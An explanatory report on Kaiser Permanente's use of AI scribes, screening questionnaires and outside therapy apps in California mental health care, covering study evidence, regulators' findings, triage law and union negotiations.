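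Some therapists may already have less choice than Staupe suggested. Marcucci-Morris represents colleagues whom Kaiser is investigating for late notes or trouble with heavy caseloads. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), she said managers often recommend Abridge to them as a way to save time and avoid further discipline, which she called coercive. Hers is the only account of this, and she gave no numbers. A manager might naturally suggest a time-saving tool to someone who is behind on notes, but a therapist who fears losing their job isn't very free to refuse.

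Kaiser says that no patient "is recorded without their knowledge and consent". But when Ligia Pacheco, a Kaiser social worker in Southern California, was a patient, her doctor told her the tool would be on instead of asking. The doctor stopped the recording when she objected but seemed uncomfortable, and Pacheco later changed doctors. Marcucci-Morris said that Kaiser trains clinicians to tell patients that the tool reduces burnout and gives clinicians more time with their families, which can make a patient feel guilty about refusing.

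*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* cites a refusal rate of under 0.5 percent at Kaiser in California, whereas Marcucci-Morris guessed that only one in ten of her own patients would agree. But the Kaiser rate covers medical visits of all kinds, and Kaiser informed patients through signs as well as spoken explanations. Patients who walk past a sign and say nothing have not refused, even though they have not really agreed. Kaiser could publish a separate refusal rate for therapy sessions.

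### The recordings and what patients will say

Kaiser told American Community Media that it keeps recordings for no more than 14 days and does not use the data to train AI models. It had earlier declined to tell Proof News exactly how long it keeps them. Abridge's privacy policy lets the company use conversations to develop products after removing identifying details, but Staupe said Abridge does not train its models on Kaiser patients' data.

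These assurances answer many of the therapists' questions, if Kaiser's contract with Abridge backs them up. Kaiser seems to have told reporters more than it told its own staff. Marcucci-Morris said managers told the bargaining committee that the technology was compliant and that checking it was not the therapists' job. Several clinicians said the consent process doesn't cover where Kaiser stores recordings, how long it keeps them or who can see them, partly because the clinicians don't know.

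Therapists have more reason than most doctors to worry about recording visits. Linda Michaels, a psychologist who co-founded the Psychotherapy Action Network, told Proof News that a therapist traditionally writes only a few sentences about a session. A transcript holds nearly an hour of what the patient said. Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, said mental health records can hurt people in custody cases, immigration matters and security clearance applications. Deleting the recording after two weeks limits the risk of a leak, but Lisa Whelan, a social worker at a Kaiser pain clinic in San Jose, would like Kaiser to delete it as soon as she finishes her note.

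The tools may also change the permanent note. *AI Hears More but Does Less in Primary Care* describes a comparison in which AI-drafted notes recorded far more about patients' psychological symptoms than other notes did. Visits with AI-drafted notes less often led to a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant or a referral to mental health care. The comparison can't show that the tool caused this, since doctors who use it may differ from those who don't. But a fuller note evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it, and it leaves more in the record for others to read.

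Therapists also fear that patients will hold back when they know software is listening. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* reports that patients sometimes hesitated or asked to turn the tool off when discussing sensitive subjects, particularly mental or sexual health. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, eight psychiatrists and four people playing patients tried consultations with and without a recording tool, and described a more authentic connection when there was less to write down. That simulation can't test whether patients hold back, because someone playing a patient has no secrets to protect. A better test would compare what real patients disclose in recorded and unrecorded sessions.

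### Kaiser's case for the tool

Kaiser argues that less paperwork leaves more attention for patients. According to KQED, mental health clinicians typically spend two and a half hours a day on notes, often in the evening. That is 12.5 hours over five days, while the sample schedule Kaiser proposed in 2022 set aside 7.5 hours a week for all work between appointments. If the typical figure applies at Kaiser, its therapists have good reason to want help with notes. Whelan called the notes Abridge drafts "pretty darn good". Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist at UC Berkeley, told KQED she loved the idea of replacing paperwork "so that human care could grow".

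Whether it would grow depends on how Kaiser uses the time, which can go to longer conversations with the same patients or to seeing more patients in a day. KQED said in its podcast that Kaiser was excited about the possibility of seeing more patients. Marcucci-Morris worries that Kaiser will make the tool mandatory, then cut therapists' time for notes and raise their caseloads, though they would still have to check the software's work for errors.

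KQED asked Kaiser in late 2025 how AI could lead to job losses during the next contract, and Kaiser did not answer. It turned down KQED's interview requests. In a statement, it denied that AI tools take the place of human care or decide on treatment, and it listed "optimizing clinicians' time" among their benefits. The statement is probably accurate about Abridge, but it covers only what Kaiser's tools do now, not what Kaiser would do with a better one. Union representatives told KQED that managers were more candid in bargaining and said they wanted "to leave our options open".

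### Studies of recording tools

Kaiser's Northern California medical group has studied its own use of recording tools. Between October 2023 and December 2024, 7,260 of its physicians used one in 2,576,627 visits, and Kaiser Permanente estimated that this saved nearly 16,000 hours of documentation. That is about 22 seconds a visit, or a little over two hours per physician in 15 months, though the heaviest users saved the most.

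Mental health physicians were among the most likely to use the tool, but the study didn't cover therapists. Physicians also chose whether to use it, so those who expected to benefit probably used it more. Of 102 doctors surveyed, 88 percent said the tool improved their interactions with patients. Of 118 patients surveyed, two thirds were comfortable with it and 8 percent felt some discomfort. The surveys were very small for a program of that size, and the doctors surveyed worked in adult and family medicine.

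Randomized trials address self-selection by assigning the tool by chance. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that gave physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, one of two recording tools or neither. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a trial of one tool at UW Health in Wisconsin, run without funding from the tool's maker. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* confirms that the tool was Abridge, so this trial is the most relevant to Kaiser. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a larger study that followed clinicians at five hospitals without randomizing them.

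| Study | Participants | Comparison | Time spent on notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | 238 physicians in 14 specialties, for two months | Random assignment to Nabla, DAX Copilot or no tool | 9.5 percent less with Nabla; no clear change with DAX Copilot |
| Afshar and Baumann | 66 clinicians, for 24 weeks | Random assignment to start using Abridge in week 1, 7 or 13 | 21 minutes less, presumably per day |
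| Mass General Brigham | More than 1,800 users and 6,770 other clinicians, for over two years | Not randomized | 16 minutes less per day, or 10 percent |
| Kaiser Permanente | 7,260 physicians, for 15 months | Not randomized | About 22 seconds less per visit |

The tools save a small amount of time. Physicians in the Los Angeles trial used theirs in only about 30 percent of visits, so regular use might save more. But people tend to overestimate how much the software helps them. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported saving hours each week, while computer logs showed that the heaviest users saved 13.6 minutes a day. A recent meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence on time saved as low in certainty. Most of the research covers two products, one of which is Abridge.

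Clinicians do seem to feel better. In the Wisconsin trial, burnout fell by 20 percent, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), though Consultant360 notes that professional fulfillment did not rise significantly. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days, but the study had no comparison group. Participants always know whether they have the tool, so some of the relief may come from hoping it will help. It may also come from something logs don't measure, such as not having to listen and type at once.

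Accuracy is a bigger concern in therapy, where a patient's exact words about suicide can matter. Kaiser's researchers gave 35 AI-generated transcripts from an early pilot an average score of 48 out of 50 and found few invented statements. The physicians in Los Angeles reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", so someone who was in the room still has to read every note.

All these studies test tools that assist a clinician. They also show roughly how much work a recording tool could remove. If it cut the time a therapist spends on notes by 10 percent, the therapist would gain about 15 minutes a day, enough for one more appointment a week. At 30 appointments a week, that is an increase of about 3 percent, which across 2,400 full-time therapists would equal the work of about 80 people. Kaiser could use this to treat more patients or to hire fewer therapists.

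Clinicians have used little of the saved time for more visits. Those at the five hospitals saw only half a patient more per week and brought in $167 more a month. Therapists are right that a recording tool can lead to fuller schedules, but the effect so far is small. Kaiser's bargaining proposals to book patients into therapists' protected time would affect therapists' schedules much more.

### Self-care apps and outside services

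It is less clear whether Kaiser offers patients a chatbot. A Kaiser Permanente flyer promotes two apps, Calm and Headspace. Calm offers guided meditations and audio for sleep. Headspace includes one-on-one sessions with human coaches, whom members in Northern California can text, according to Kaiser Permanente's *The Headspace Care app*. Headspace also introduced an AI companion called Ebb in 2024, but it is unclear whether Kaiser's members can use it.

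The chatbots that worried experts at the San Francisco hearing would belong to outside companies. In its July 2026 complaint, the National Union of Healthcare Workers named several of the companies that take Kaiser's patients, including Meru Health and Two Chairs, but did not say that any of them used a chatbot. Meru patients get some sessions with a licensed therapist. So there is little evidence that Kaiser's patients already get therapy from AI, though the companies could change what they offer without Kaiser announcing it.

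The apps can still take the place of an appointment. Harimandir Khalsa, the Walnut Creek triage clinician, told Romeo that sleep exercises would do nothing for a patient who can't sleep because of a manic episode. Marcucci-Morris said she had seen patients finish Meru's 12-week program more depressed than when they began. These cases show that some patients need somebody to check on them before the 12 weeks are over, but she wouldn't normally meet the patients who got better, so her experience can't show how well the program works.

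Patients can decline these services, but they may then have to phone to get any other care. In two of the union's E-visit tests, the only on-screen alternative to Meru was to book no appointment. What happens to patients' data is also less clear than with Abridge, because each company has its own privacy policy and Kaiser has said little about what information it receives from them.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

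A trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, provides the best-known evidence that generative AI can treat patients. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 adults with depression or generalized anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list.

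Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 percent in the Therabot group and symptoms of anxiety by 31 percent. People on the waiting list also improved, as people often do after enrolling in a study at a bad time in their lives. After four weeks, depressed participants with the chatbot had improved by about 6 points on the PHQ-9, and those without it by a little under 3. That difference of more than 3 points is worthwhile and could move a patient from moderate to mild depression. Participants also rated their bond with the software about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a therapist.

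The trial compared Therabot with no treatment, so it can't show that the chatbot works as well as a therapist. That comparison is fair for people who would otherwise get no help. Maya Sandalow of the Bipartisan Policy Center told KQED that any new tool should be judged against the status quo, which she called a mental health crisis. But Kaiser's members have paid for care and are supposed to see a therapist within 10 business days, so for them the right comparison is with that therapist.

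The Therabot researchers excluded anyone who was actively suicidal, manic or psychotic, and staff read the conversations afterward. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate the chatbot had written. Those 28 interventions, among roughly 100 users in a few weeks, would be a lot for a health system that had not assigned anyone to make them.

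In *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (2025), Liana Spytska randomly assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones to either daily use of a chatbot called Friend or an hour of psychotherapy three times a week. Anxiety fell by 30 to 35 percent with the chatbot and 45 to 50 percent with the therapists, depending on the scale. Three hours a week is far more therapy than most Kaiser patients can expect, and sessions held weekly or every few weeks might have beaten the chatbot by less or not at all. The trial was small, and women living through a war may respond differently from patients in California.

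The software in these trials is now old. Language models have improved greatly since the Dartmouth team built Therabot, and a chatbot based on a current model might do considerably better, so the trials are a poor guide to the limits of AI therapy. They also don't show that a newer product is safe, since a more fluent chatbot can still agree too readily with a patient who is wrong. Halpern told KQED that chatbots had potential in cognitive behavioral therapy, which follows a fairly set method, but was much more doubtful about therapy that works through the relationship between patient and therapist.

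Jacobson told about 200 therapists at a training webinar in October 2025 that there was "no possibility in your lifetime that you all will feel replaced by AI". His trial can't support such a confident forecast, and some therapists already felt replaced. Brittany Beard, the Vallejo therapist whom Kaiser moved out of triage, told KQED that she felt replaced by an app, though she still had a job. Merage Ghane, a psychologist at the Coalition for Health AI, said that therapists can be replaced.

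### AI at intake

Intake is the work Kaiser has changed most, and large studies in England have covered AI that does part of it. The AI is a chatbot made by Limbic, whose software Kaiser was evaluating in April 2026. Patients who refer themselves to the National Health Service's talking therapy program can answer the chatbot's questions about their symptoms and circumstances, and clinicians get the answers before the assessment.

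Max Rollwage, Johanna Habicht and colleagues studied 64,862 patients in *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments* (2023). Services that adopted the chatbot had shorter waits for an assessment, fewer dropouts and fewer patients who later had to switch treatments than comparable services. In *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (2024), Habicht and colleagues studied 129,400 patients at 28 services. Referrals rose by 15 percent at services using the chatbot and 6 percent at the others, with larger increases among ethnic minority and nonbinary patients.

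These results are promising, particularly the fall in treatment changes, which suggests that the chatbot helped clinicians place patients correctly. But Limbic's own staff did much of the research, and the services chose to adopt the software rather than being randomly assigned it. Services keen to try new technology may also be improving in other ways. The rise in referrals measures access to care, and doesn't show that the chatbot identified who was seriously ill.

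In England, a clinician still assesses the patient after the chatbot, which is the most important detail for Kaiser. The studies therefore support using AI to prepare for a conversation with a professional. They provide much less evidence about a system like Kaiser's E-visit, in which patients get a recommendation without that conversation. If Kaiser adopted Limbic and had a clinician assess patients afterward, therapists might get back some of the triage work they lost. If it used Limbic in place of the telephone representatives, it would still have an unlicensed screener, though possibly a better one.

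Limbic also makes Limbic Care, a chatbot that teaches patients cognitive behavioral techniques. Ross Harper, the company's chief executive, told NPR that it could help someone who was awake at 3 a.m. The chatbot is closer to what Kaiser's therapists fear, but Kaiser says its interest in Limbic is in helping members get care, which sounds more like the intake product. John Torous, director of digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, said that AI tools for clinical use were exciting but "not well tested". He expects therapists and chatbots to share the work, with chatbots helping patients practice skills between sessions.

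Workers at Rogers Behavioral Health in Wisconsin, which uses Limbic for intake, have reported worse results than the English studies found. Kate Zolandz, a former therapist there, told Romeo that inappropriate placements increased after Rogers introduced the software, though she gave no figures. She also said it seemed not to screen for past aggression. Rogers generally treats sicker patients than England's talking therapy program does, so a tool that works well in the English program might fail at Rogers.

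### Which tasks AI could take over

The studies show that software can already take over some tasks. It can draft a therapist's notes, though checking them uses up part of the time saved. It can also collect a patient's history before an assessment, probably more thoroughly than Kaiser's telephone script of one to four questions. Patients with mild or moderate depression or anxiety can do better with a human-supervised chatbot than on a waiting list. A health system that gave some of these patients a chatbot instead of short-term therapy could cite early evidence for it, but would not know how much benefit they would lose.

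There is no comparable evidence for high-risk patients. The Therabot trial excluded them, and the English chatbot referred its patients to clinicians. Excluding high-risk patients is reasonable in a treatment trial, but triage exists largely to find them, and nobody knows in advance which callers they are.

Even a fairly large trial could miss a serious weakness. Suppose 1,000 new patients use an AI intake tool and 10 of them are in real danger of suicide. If the tool misses one such patient in ten on average, there is about a one in three chance that it will catch all 10 and appear perfect. Reliably detecting such a weakness would require a study of many thousands of patients. Kaiser has millions of members and its own research division, so it is one of the few organizations that could run such a study before deciding whether to use Limbic.

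## What regulators have found and what California law requires

The California Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) was investigating Kaiser's mental health care before Kaiser introduced the E-visit or the new phone line. Its findings are the evidence most independent of the two sides, although complaints from clinicians and patients helped start the main investigation. Most of the findings concern late appointments and weak supervision. DMHC has not yet publicly ruled on whether clerks or software may screen new patients.

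### The 2023 settlement

Complaints to DMHC about mental health care at Kaiser rose by 20 percent in 2021. In May 2022 DMHC opened a special investigation, which it calls a non-routine survey, into intake, scheduling and treatment decisions across California. In August it opened a second investigation, into whether patients could get care during the ten-week strike. State law requires health plans, even during a strike, to offer a first appointment within 10 business days of a request and any needed follow-up within another 10.

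Kaiser settled both cases in October 2023. It agreed to a $50 million fine, the largest the California Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) had ever imposed, and pledged $150 million over five years for programs to help Californians in general, beyond what it already owed its members. According to the department's *DMHC, Kaiser Permanente Reach Settlement Agreement* (2023), Kaiser had cancelled appointments during the strike and often failed to replace them in time. It also had too few facilities for intensive treatment, handled complaints poorly and did not properly refer patients outside its network when nobody inside it was available.

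Kaiser's health plan reported revenue of $91.4 billion for 2022, so the fine was less than five hours' revenue. Its previous fine over mental health care, which it agreed to in 2014, was $4 million.

Kaiser admitted more than companies often do when they settle. In the *Settlement Agreement*, Kaiser and the California Department of Managed Health Care stipulated that Kaiser had been "unable to consistently maintain compliance" with the state's quality rules, despite several earlier agreements to fix the problem. According to the San Francisco Chronicle, Kaiser's chief executive, Greg Adams, said that in the agreement Kaiser took "full accountability for our performance during the survey period including our shortcomings".

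DMHC accepted that the pandemic had created unprecedented demand and that the strike had made things worse. But it traced the oversight problems back to 2006, when it investigated Kaiser's kidney transplant program. DMHC found late mental health appointments in its 2012 survey, and in 2015 Kaiser still had not corrected two problems in its mental health program. Kaiser agreed to another corrective plan in 2017 and reported finishing it in July 2020, less than two years before DMHC opened the next investigation.

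DMHC partly blamed Kaiser's structure. The health plan did not have enough access to the medical groups' data to check on them, and it did not always step in when it should have. Because the health plan is legally responsible for members' care, it can't answer a complaint about triage by saying that the medical group designed the system.

The settlement also protects Kaiser from further penalties for violations before the signing date that the survey might find. It doesn't cover use of the E-visit after the signing date, or the new phone line, which Kaiser introduced three months after that date.

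### The survey of February 2025

The California Department of Managed Health Care published the results of its survey of Kaiser in February 2025. Its director, Mary Watanabe, told legislators in a hearing transcribed by CalMatters that the department had found 20 deficiencies: 11 in Northern California, eight in Southern California and one statewide. Most concerned urgent, routine and follow-up appointments that came too late. Kaiser had corrected only one of the 20.

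The finding most relevant to the strike concerns suicide risk. DMHC wrote that professional standards require clinicians to screen patients for suicide risk or assess it "during triage, intake, and as indicated thereafter". It concluded that Kaiser's quality program did not provide enough oversight to ensure they did. In a footnote, it cited the Joint Commission, which accredits health care organizations and names the PHQ-9 as one acceptable screening tool. Patients who report suicidal thoughts should then get a fuller risk assessment.

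NUHW's July 2026 complaint about the E-visit overstates an earlier DMHC finding when it argues that the agency has already cited Kaiser for "this precise violation". DMHC conducted its survey interviews in November 2022, about a year before Kaiser introduced the E-visit, and it criticized Kaiser's supervision of suicide screening rather than any questionnaire. Licensed therapists were still taking new patients' calls in Northern California at the time, so if the finding covers that region, some of the lapses happened under the system the union wants back.

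It may not cover that region. Courthouse News' *Kaiser accused of illegally using clerical staff, algorithms to triage suicidal patients* (2025) describes it as one of Kaiser's violations in Southern California, where the union says clerks replaced therapists in triage from 2019. That would fit the union's argument better, though it still wouldn't prove that the clerks caused the problem.

The finding hurts Kaiser in a different way, because DMHC wrote down what it expects at triage. In the union's test runs in spring 2026, more than a year after DMHC's report, the E-visit still left out the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts. That omission falls short of the standard DMHC described if the E-visit counts as triage. Otherwise, Kaiser can say the screening takes place at the first appointment, up to 10 business days later.

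LAist reported that DMHC planned a follow-up survey within 18 months, or by about August 2026. That survey would be the first in which DMHC could examine the new triage system in Northern California.

### The federal settlement over questionnaires

On February 10, 2026, five weeks before the strike, Kaiser settled several investigations by the US Department of Labor, which oversees employer health coverage. Kaiser agreed to pay a $2.8 million penalty and at least $28.3 million to members who had paid for mental health or addiction treatment outside its network.

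The department had accused Kaiser of keeping too small a network and of having "used patient responses to questionnaires to improperly prevent patients from receiving care". The second accusation is the closest any government agency has come to the union's complaint about screening. Federal investigators raised this similar concern before the strike, which suggests that the union's worry is more than a bargaining tactic.

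But the settlement resolved the accusation without proving it, and the department's announcement did not identify the questionnaires or specify whether software, clerks, or clinicians had acted on the answers. The questionnaires could include the E-visit, the program that clerks use in Southern California, or the online form that patients complete before a first appointment. Members can claim for treatment as far back as January 2021, almost three years before the E-visit existed, so at least some of the practices under investigation probably predated it.

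The case fell under the Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Kaiser Settles Mental Health Probes With Labor Department* (2026). This federal law bars health plans from limiting mental health care more strictly than care for physical illness. Bloomberg Tax reported that Kaiser was accused of using questionnaires to "improperly deny coverage". If that is right, the Labor Department thought Kaiser used the questionnaires for more than suggesting a suitable appointment.

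Kaiser promised to shorten waits, monitor its network and improve how it reviews care so that members get the treatment they need. The department did not announce a ban on screening questionnaires. NUHW sent its E-visit complaint to the department and DMHC, and asked for larger penalties because Kaiser had already settled with both.

### Kaiser's progress reports

The 2023 settlement gave Kaiser two years, which the state could extend, to carry out a corrective plan, according to the National Union of Healthcare Workers' *Kaiser Mental Health Settlement*. When the two years were up in October 2025, the union complained that Kaiser had delivered the plan almost a year late and that DMHC had not released any progress reports. The plan's lateness probably explains some of the 19 uncorrected problems, since Kaiser didn't start work on many of them until 2025. As of its April 2026 report, Kaiser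 expected to finish the last items by the end of September.

Kaiser says it met or exceeded the state's access requirements throughout the year to December 2025. It told Becker's Behavioral Health that members wait an average of six days for a non-urgent appointment and get urgent ones within 48 hours. This doesn't necessarily contradict DMHC's findings, because its survey started in 2022, before Kaiser added thousands of outside therapists.

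The claim is hard to check because Kaiser Permanente's April 2026 report did not give the percentage of patients seen on time, which the corrective plan lists as a measure. The average wait could be six days even if many people waited three weeks. The law also lets a qualified clinician approve a longer wait if it would not harm the patient, so a late appointment can still comply. The treating therapist can make that judgment for follow-up visits, but a new patient who has spoken only to a telephone service representative has no treating therapist, so another clinician would have to review the case.

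Kaiser also presents its redesigned intake to the state as an improvement. In its first progress report, Kaiser described a new "front door" in Northern California with a single phone number, online booking of first appointments, and "fewer touch points and redundancies prior to starting treatment". By April 2026 it had added addiction therapy appointments to the same phone line. Patients may find this simpler, especially those who used to call several departments. But Kaiser did not mention in the April report that unlicensed staff answer the calls, so DMHC would not be approving that arrangement by accepting the report.

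Two of Kaiser's promises in the corrective plan are hard to reconcile with the E-visit. Kaiser promised to confirm that it does not send patients to outside therapists "based solely on determinations around acuity", meaning how severe their symptoms are. In the union's tests, the E-visit seemed to do almost exactly that, because its only information about each patient was the answers about symptoms. Kaiser also promised that a clinician would assess the risk to every member who files a grievance about a late appointment, but a patient with the highest possible E-visit scores may not get such an assessment.

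Kaiser's work on suicide risk was unfinished in April. It had reviewed its policies and extended its audits of risk assessments to follow-up visits, and it expected to finish by the end of June. These audits can show whether therapists ask about suicide and record the answer, but they won't detect suicidal patients who were sent to an app by the E-visit and never saw a therapist.

The corrective plan includes preparations for strikes. Kaiser reported that it used these preparations on March 18 and returned patients to their therapists afterward, but it gave no figures.

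### Who may do triage in California

California requires health plans to provide triage by phone at all hours. Patients must be able to speak within 30 minutes to a physician, a registered nurse or another qualified health professional trained in triage. The law defines triage as assessing a patient's symptoms, through communication with such a professional, to decide how urgently the patient needs care.

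Unlicensed staff may ask a patient questions on behalf of licensed staff in order to refer the patient to a licensed staff member. But unlicensed staff may not "under any circumstances" use the answers to assess the patient's condition or to "determine when an enrollee needs to be seen by a licensed medical professional".

When a caller reports thoughts of self-harm, Kaiser's telephone representative transfers the call to a licensed therapist, as the law allows. Compliance is less clear when callers don't reach a therapist that day. If the representative hears about a patient's symptoms and books an urgent appointment within 48 hours, or an ordinary one within 10 business days, someone has decided how soon the patient needs to be seen, and NUHW argues that the representative made that decision.

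Kaiser contends that its clerks only match patients with appointments. It could add that an appointment with a therapist is a referral to licensed staff. The law's wording gives this argument some support, but under that interpretation the ban would apply to few screening calls, because almost all of them end in some kind of appointment. The law as NUHW quotes it also has no exception for staff who follow a clinician-approved script.

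Kaiser's practice is easier to defend when a patient simply asks for an urgent appointment and the representative agrees, because the law doesn't require a nurse or therapist to take every booking. The law does restrict what unlicensed staff do with answers about symptoms, so the union's case is strongest for patients whom representatives sort into "mild to moderate" and send to a particular program.

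Courthouse News noted that the state had not explicitly cited Kaiser for using clerks or algorithms, which gives Kaiser's position some support. The survey included intake in Southern California, where clerks had been screening patients for about three years. DMHC may have thought the practice was legal, but it may also have concentrated on waiting times and not considered the question.

The triage rule fits the E-visit less well. The ban applies to "an unlicensed staff person", not to software. Triage legally means communicating with a professional, so Kaiser could argue that an online questionnaire is an optional step before triage. NUHW uses the same definition to argue that patients who use the E-visit don't get the triage the law promises them until their first appointment, and that those sent to apps or classes may never get it.

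Kaiser responds that patients can phone at any time. But callers to the usual mental health line first reach a telephone representative, so Kaiser's defense of the E-visit depends partly on whether its phone system is legal.

### When software may not decide

California's Senate Bill 1120 took effect in January 2025, more than a year after Kaiser introduced the E-visit. It applies to health plans that use "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review whether care is medically necessary. The plan must ensure that the tool does not replace health care providers' decision-making or harm patients, even indirectly. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

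The law defines artificial intelligence as "an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy" and can infer from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition is broad enough to include chatbots, older machine learning and many prediction programs. It probably excludes a questionnaire that only adds up points, but the law's restrictions also cover algorithms.

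The rule covers what insurers call utilization review or utilization management. For example, a doctor requests 20 therapy sessions for a patient, and the insurer approves them, refuses them or allows only 10. If a program made that decision alone, the insurer would be breaking the law.

An E-visit happens earlier than this. The patient has not seen a therapist, and no therapist has asked Kaiser to approve anything.

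### What an E-visit recommendation counts as

The complaint about the E-visit depends largely on whether its recommendation is a suggestion or a decision about what care the patient may have. NUHW argues that it is a decision, because members can't get covered therapy without a referral from Kaiser. The union calls the system "substantially determinative and inflexible" and notes that the only treatment offered in the moderate test was virtual therapy with one outside company. By the union's reasoning, software has decided that in-person therapy isn't medically necessary.

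Kaiser says that the E-visit does not use AI to "determine medical necessity" and is just one way of getting care. That denial is only about AI, but Kaiser could use parts of the law to argue that the E-visit doesn't determine medical necessity at all. The main provision on utilization review refers to "requests by providers". Under the provision on software, a licensed professional is supposed to consider "the requesting provider's recommendation", but there is no such recommendation when a patient fills out a form at home.

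The union can point to another part of the software provision, which refers more generally to "requests for covered health care services" without specifying who makes them. A depressed patient who logs in to look for therapy is surely requesting a service. The 2023 settlement also requires Kaiser to base timely care on "individualized determinations of medical necessity", and adding up a patient's answers involves very little individual determination.

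In a report on another health plan, the California Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) grouped some findings under the heading "Utilization Management, including Triage and Screening". This is slight evidence that DMHC connects the two subjects. If triage is a form of utilization management, the software rule is more likely to cover a triage tool. But a heading is not a legal ruling, and DMHC may have put the subjects together only for convenience.

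Cases where a patient disagrees with the recommendation would be better evidence. Suppose someone with moderate depression is offered Meru Health but wants to see a Kaiser therapist in person. If that patient can phone and book the appointment without an argument, the E-visit only made a suggestion. If the representative sees the score and refuses, or says that Meru is all the patient qualifies for, software has in effect denied or changed the care. The union's tests stopped at the recommendation screen, so they don't show what happens next. DMHC could check by following a sample of patients through Kaiser's records.

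NUHW makes three further legal arguments:

- **The wrong assessment tool.** When a health plan decides what level of mental health care a patient needs, state law requires it to use specified criteria, such as LOCUS for mental health and ASAM for addiction. These consider several aspects of a patient's situation, whereas the E-visit covers only symptoms of depression and anxiety. Kaiser has made the required criteria available to its therapists, but that doesn't help if software chooses the level of care first. The argument again depends on the recommendation being a decision.
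- **Practicing without a license.** California's licensing laws include assessment in the work of psychologists and therapists, and for professional counselors this covers "selecting, administering, scoring, and interpreting tests". Taken literally, this could make it illegal for a receptionist to add up a PHQ-9 score, which seems unlikely to be what legislators meant. This is probably the weakest of the three.
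- **Unequal treatment.** Health plans may not put barriers in front of mental health appointments that don't exist for other care. Kaiser's research division wrote that a health professional reviews the answers patients give in e-visits. If that happens for acne but not for depression, the union has a good argument, and it doesn't need to show that the E-visit uses AI or makes medical necessity decisions.

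The phone complaint looks easier to win than the E-visit complaint. The law specifically bans unlicensed staff from deciding when patients need to be seen, and by the union's account Kaiser's representatives come very close to doing that. For the E-visit complaint, DMHC would first have to decide that a recommendation to a new patient is the kind of decision the software rule covers. Both rules may fit poorly, because legislators wrote one for telephone calls and the other for insurers' approval systems.

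### The complaints so far

| NUHW complaint to DMHC | Subject | Publicly known status |
|---|---|---|
| April 8, 2025 | Clerks and a scoring program in Southern California | No public ruling known |
| July 2025 | Telephone representatives in Northern California | "Still unaddressed" in July 2026, according to NUHW |
| July 20, 2026 | The E-visit in Northern California | Under investigation in late July 2026 |

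The National Union of Healthcare Workers (2025) described the northern phone system as a threat to thousands of members a week. A year later, the union was still asking DMHC to act. CalMatters reported that DMHC was investigating the E-visit complaint but would not discuss the details, which are confidential by law. The union wants DMHC to impose larger fines than before and order Kaiser to stop using both systems.

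DMHC told CalMatters that this was the first union complaint it had received about a health plan's supposed use of algorithms and AI in mental health care. This is puzzling because the April 2025 complaint also described an algorithm. Becker's Behavioral Health mentions another complaint, from 2024, about automated reviews of whether patients needed therapy at Rula Health, an outside network that Kaiser uses. DMHC may have classified the earlier complaints as being about unlicensed staff or contractors. The Rula complaint seems closer to ordinary utilization review, so the software rule might be easier to apply to it, but that rule was not yet in force when the union complained.

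DMHC may not rule on Kaiser's E-visit soon. It took 33 months from opening its 2022 survey to publish the results. At that pace, the ruling would come in the spring of 2029, and by then Kaiser could have replaced the tool with one that is clearly AI.

### Newer laws on AI in mental health care

Two California laws that took effect in January 2026 deal with AI more directly, but neither clearly covers Kaiser's screening. Assembly Bill 489 prohibits AI systems from giving the impression that a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. Kaiser asks E-visit patients to "provide important health information to your doctor", which could mislead them if no doctor reads the information before the recommendation appears. But the law applies only to AI, so it probably doesn't cover a simple scoring program. It also wouldn't help callers who mistake a telephone representative for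 a therapist.

Senate Bill 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The E-visit isn't a companion chatbot, but the law might matter if one of Kaiser's outside companies offered patients a similar chatbot.

Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own, while allowing therapists to use it for administrative work such as scheduling and notes. A ban like this would address what Kaiser's therapists most fear will happen. It would do less about the changes they have already seen, because Illinois, like California, defines AI as a system that infers its outputs, and its ban does not cover telephone clerks or simple scoring rules.

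## Negotiations, mediation and public pressure after the strike

Kaiser and NUHW met again on March 25, a week after the strike, and on March 31. The union brought revised proposals on new technology, general raises, extra pay for bilingual therapists and raises for long service. This was some progress, since neither side had offered anything new at their last meeting before the strike.

According to NUHW, Kaiser's chief negotiator rejected both proposals on April 24 and presented the package Kaiser had offered at several earlier sessions, with a slight "change in wording". Neither side seems to have published the union's revised technology proposal. It may have been softer than the Southern California AI clause, but by June NUHW was insisting on that clause.

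On May 1 the union filed the labor charge accusing Kaiser of refusing to bargain or bargaining in bad faith. The two sides then went about a month without meeting.

### The committee and the 34th session

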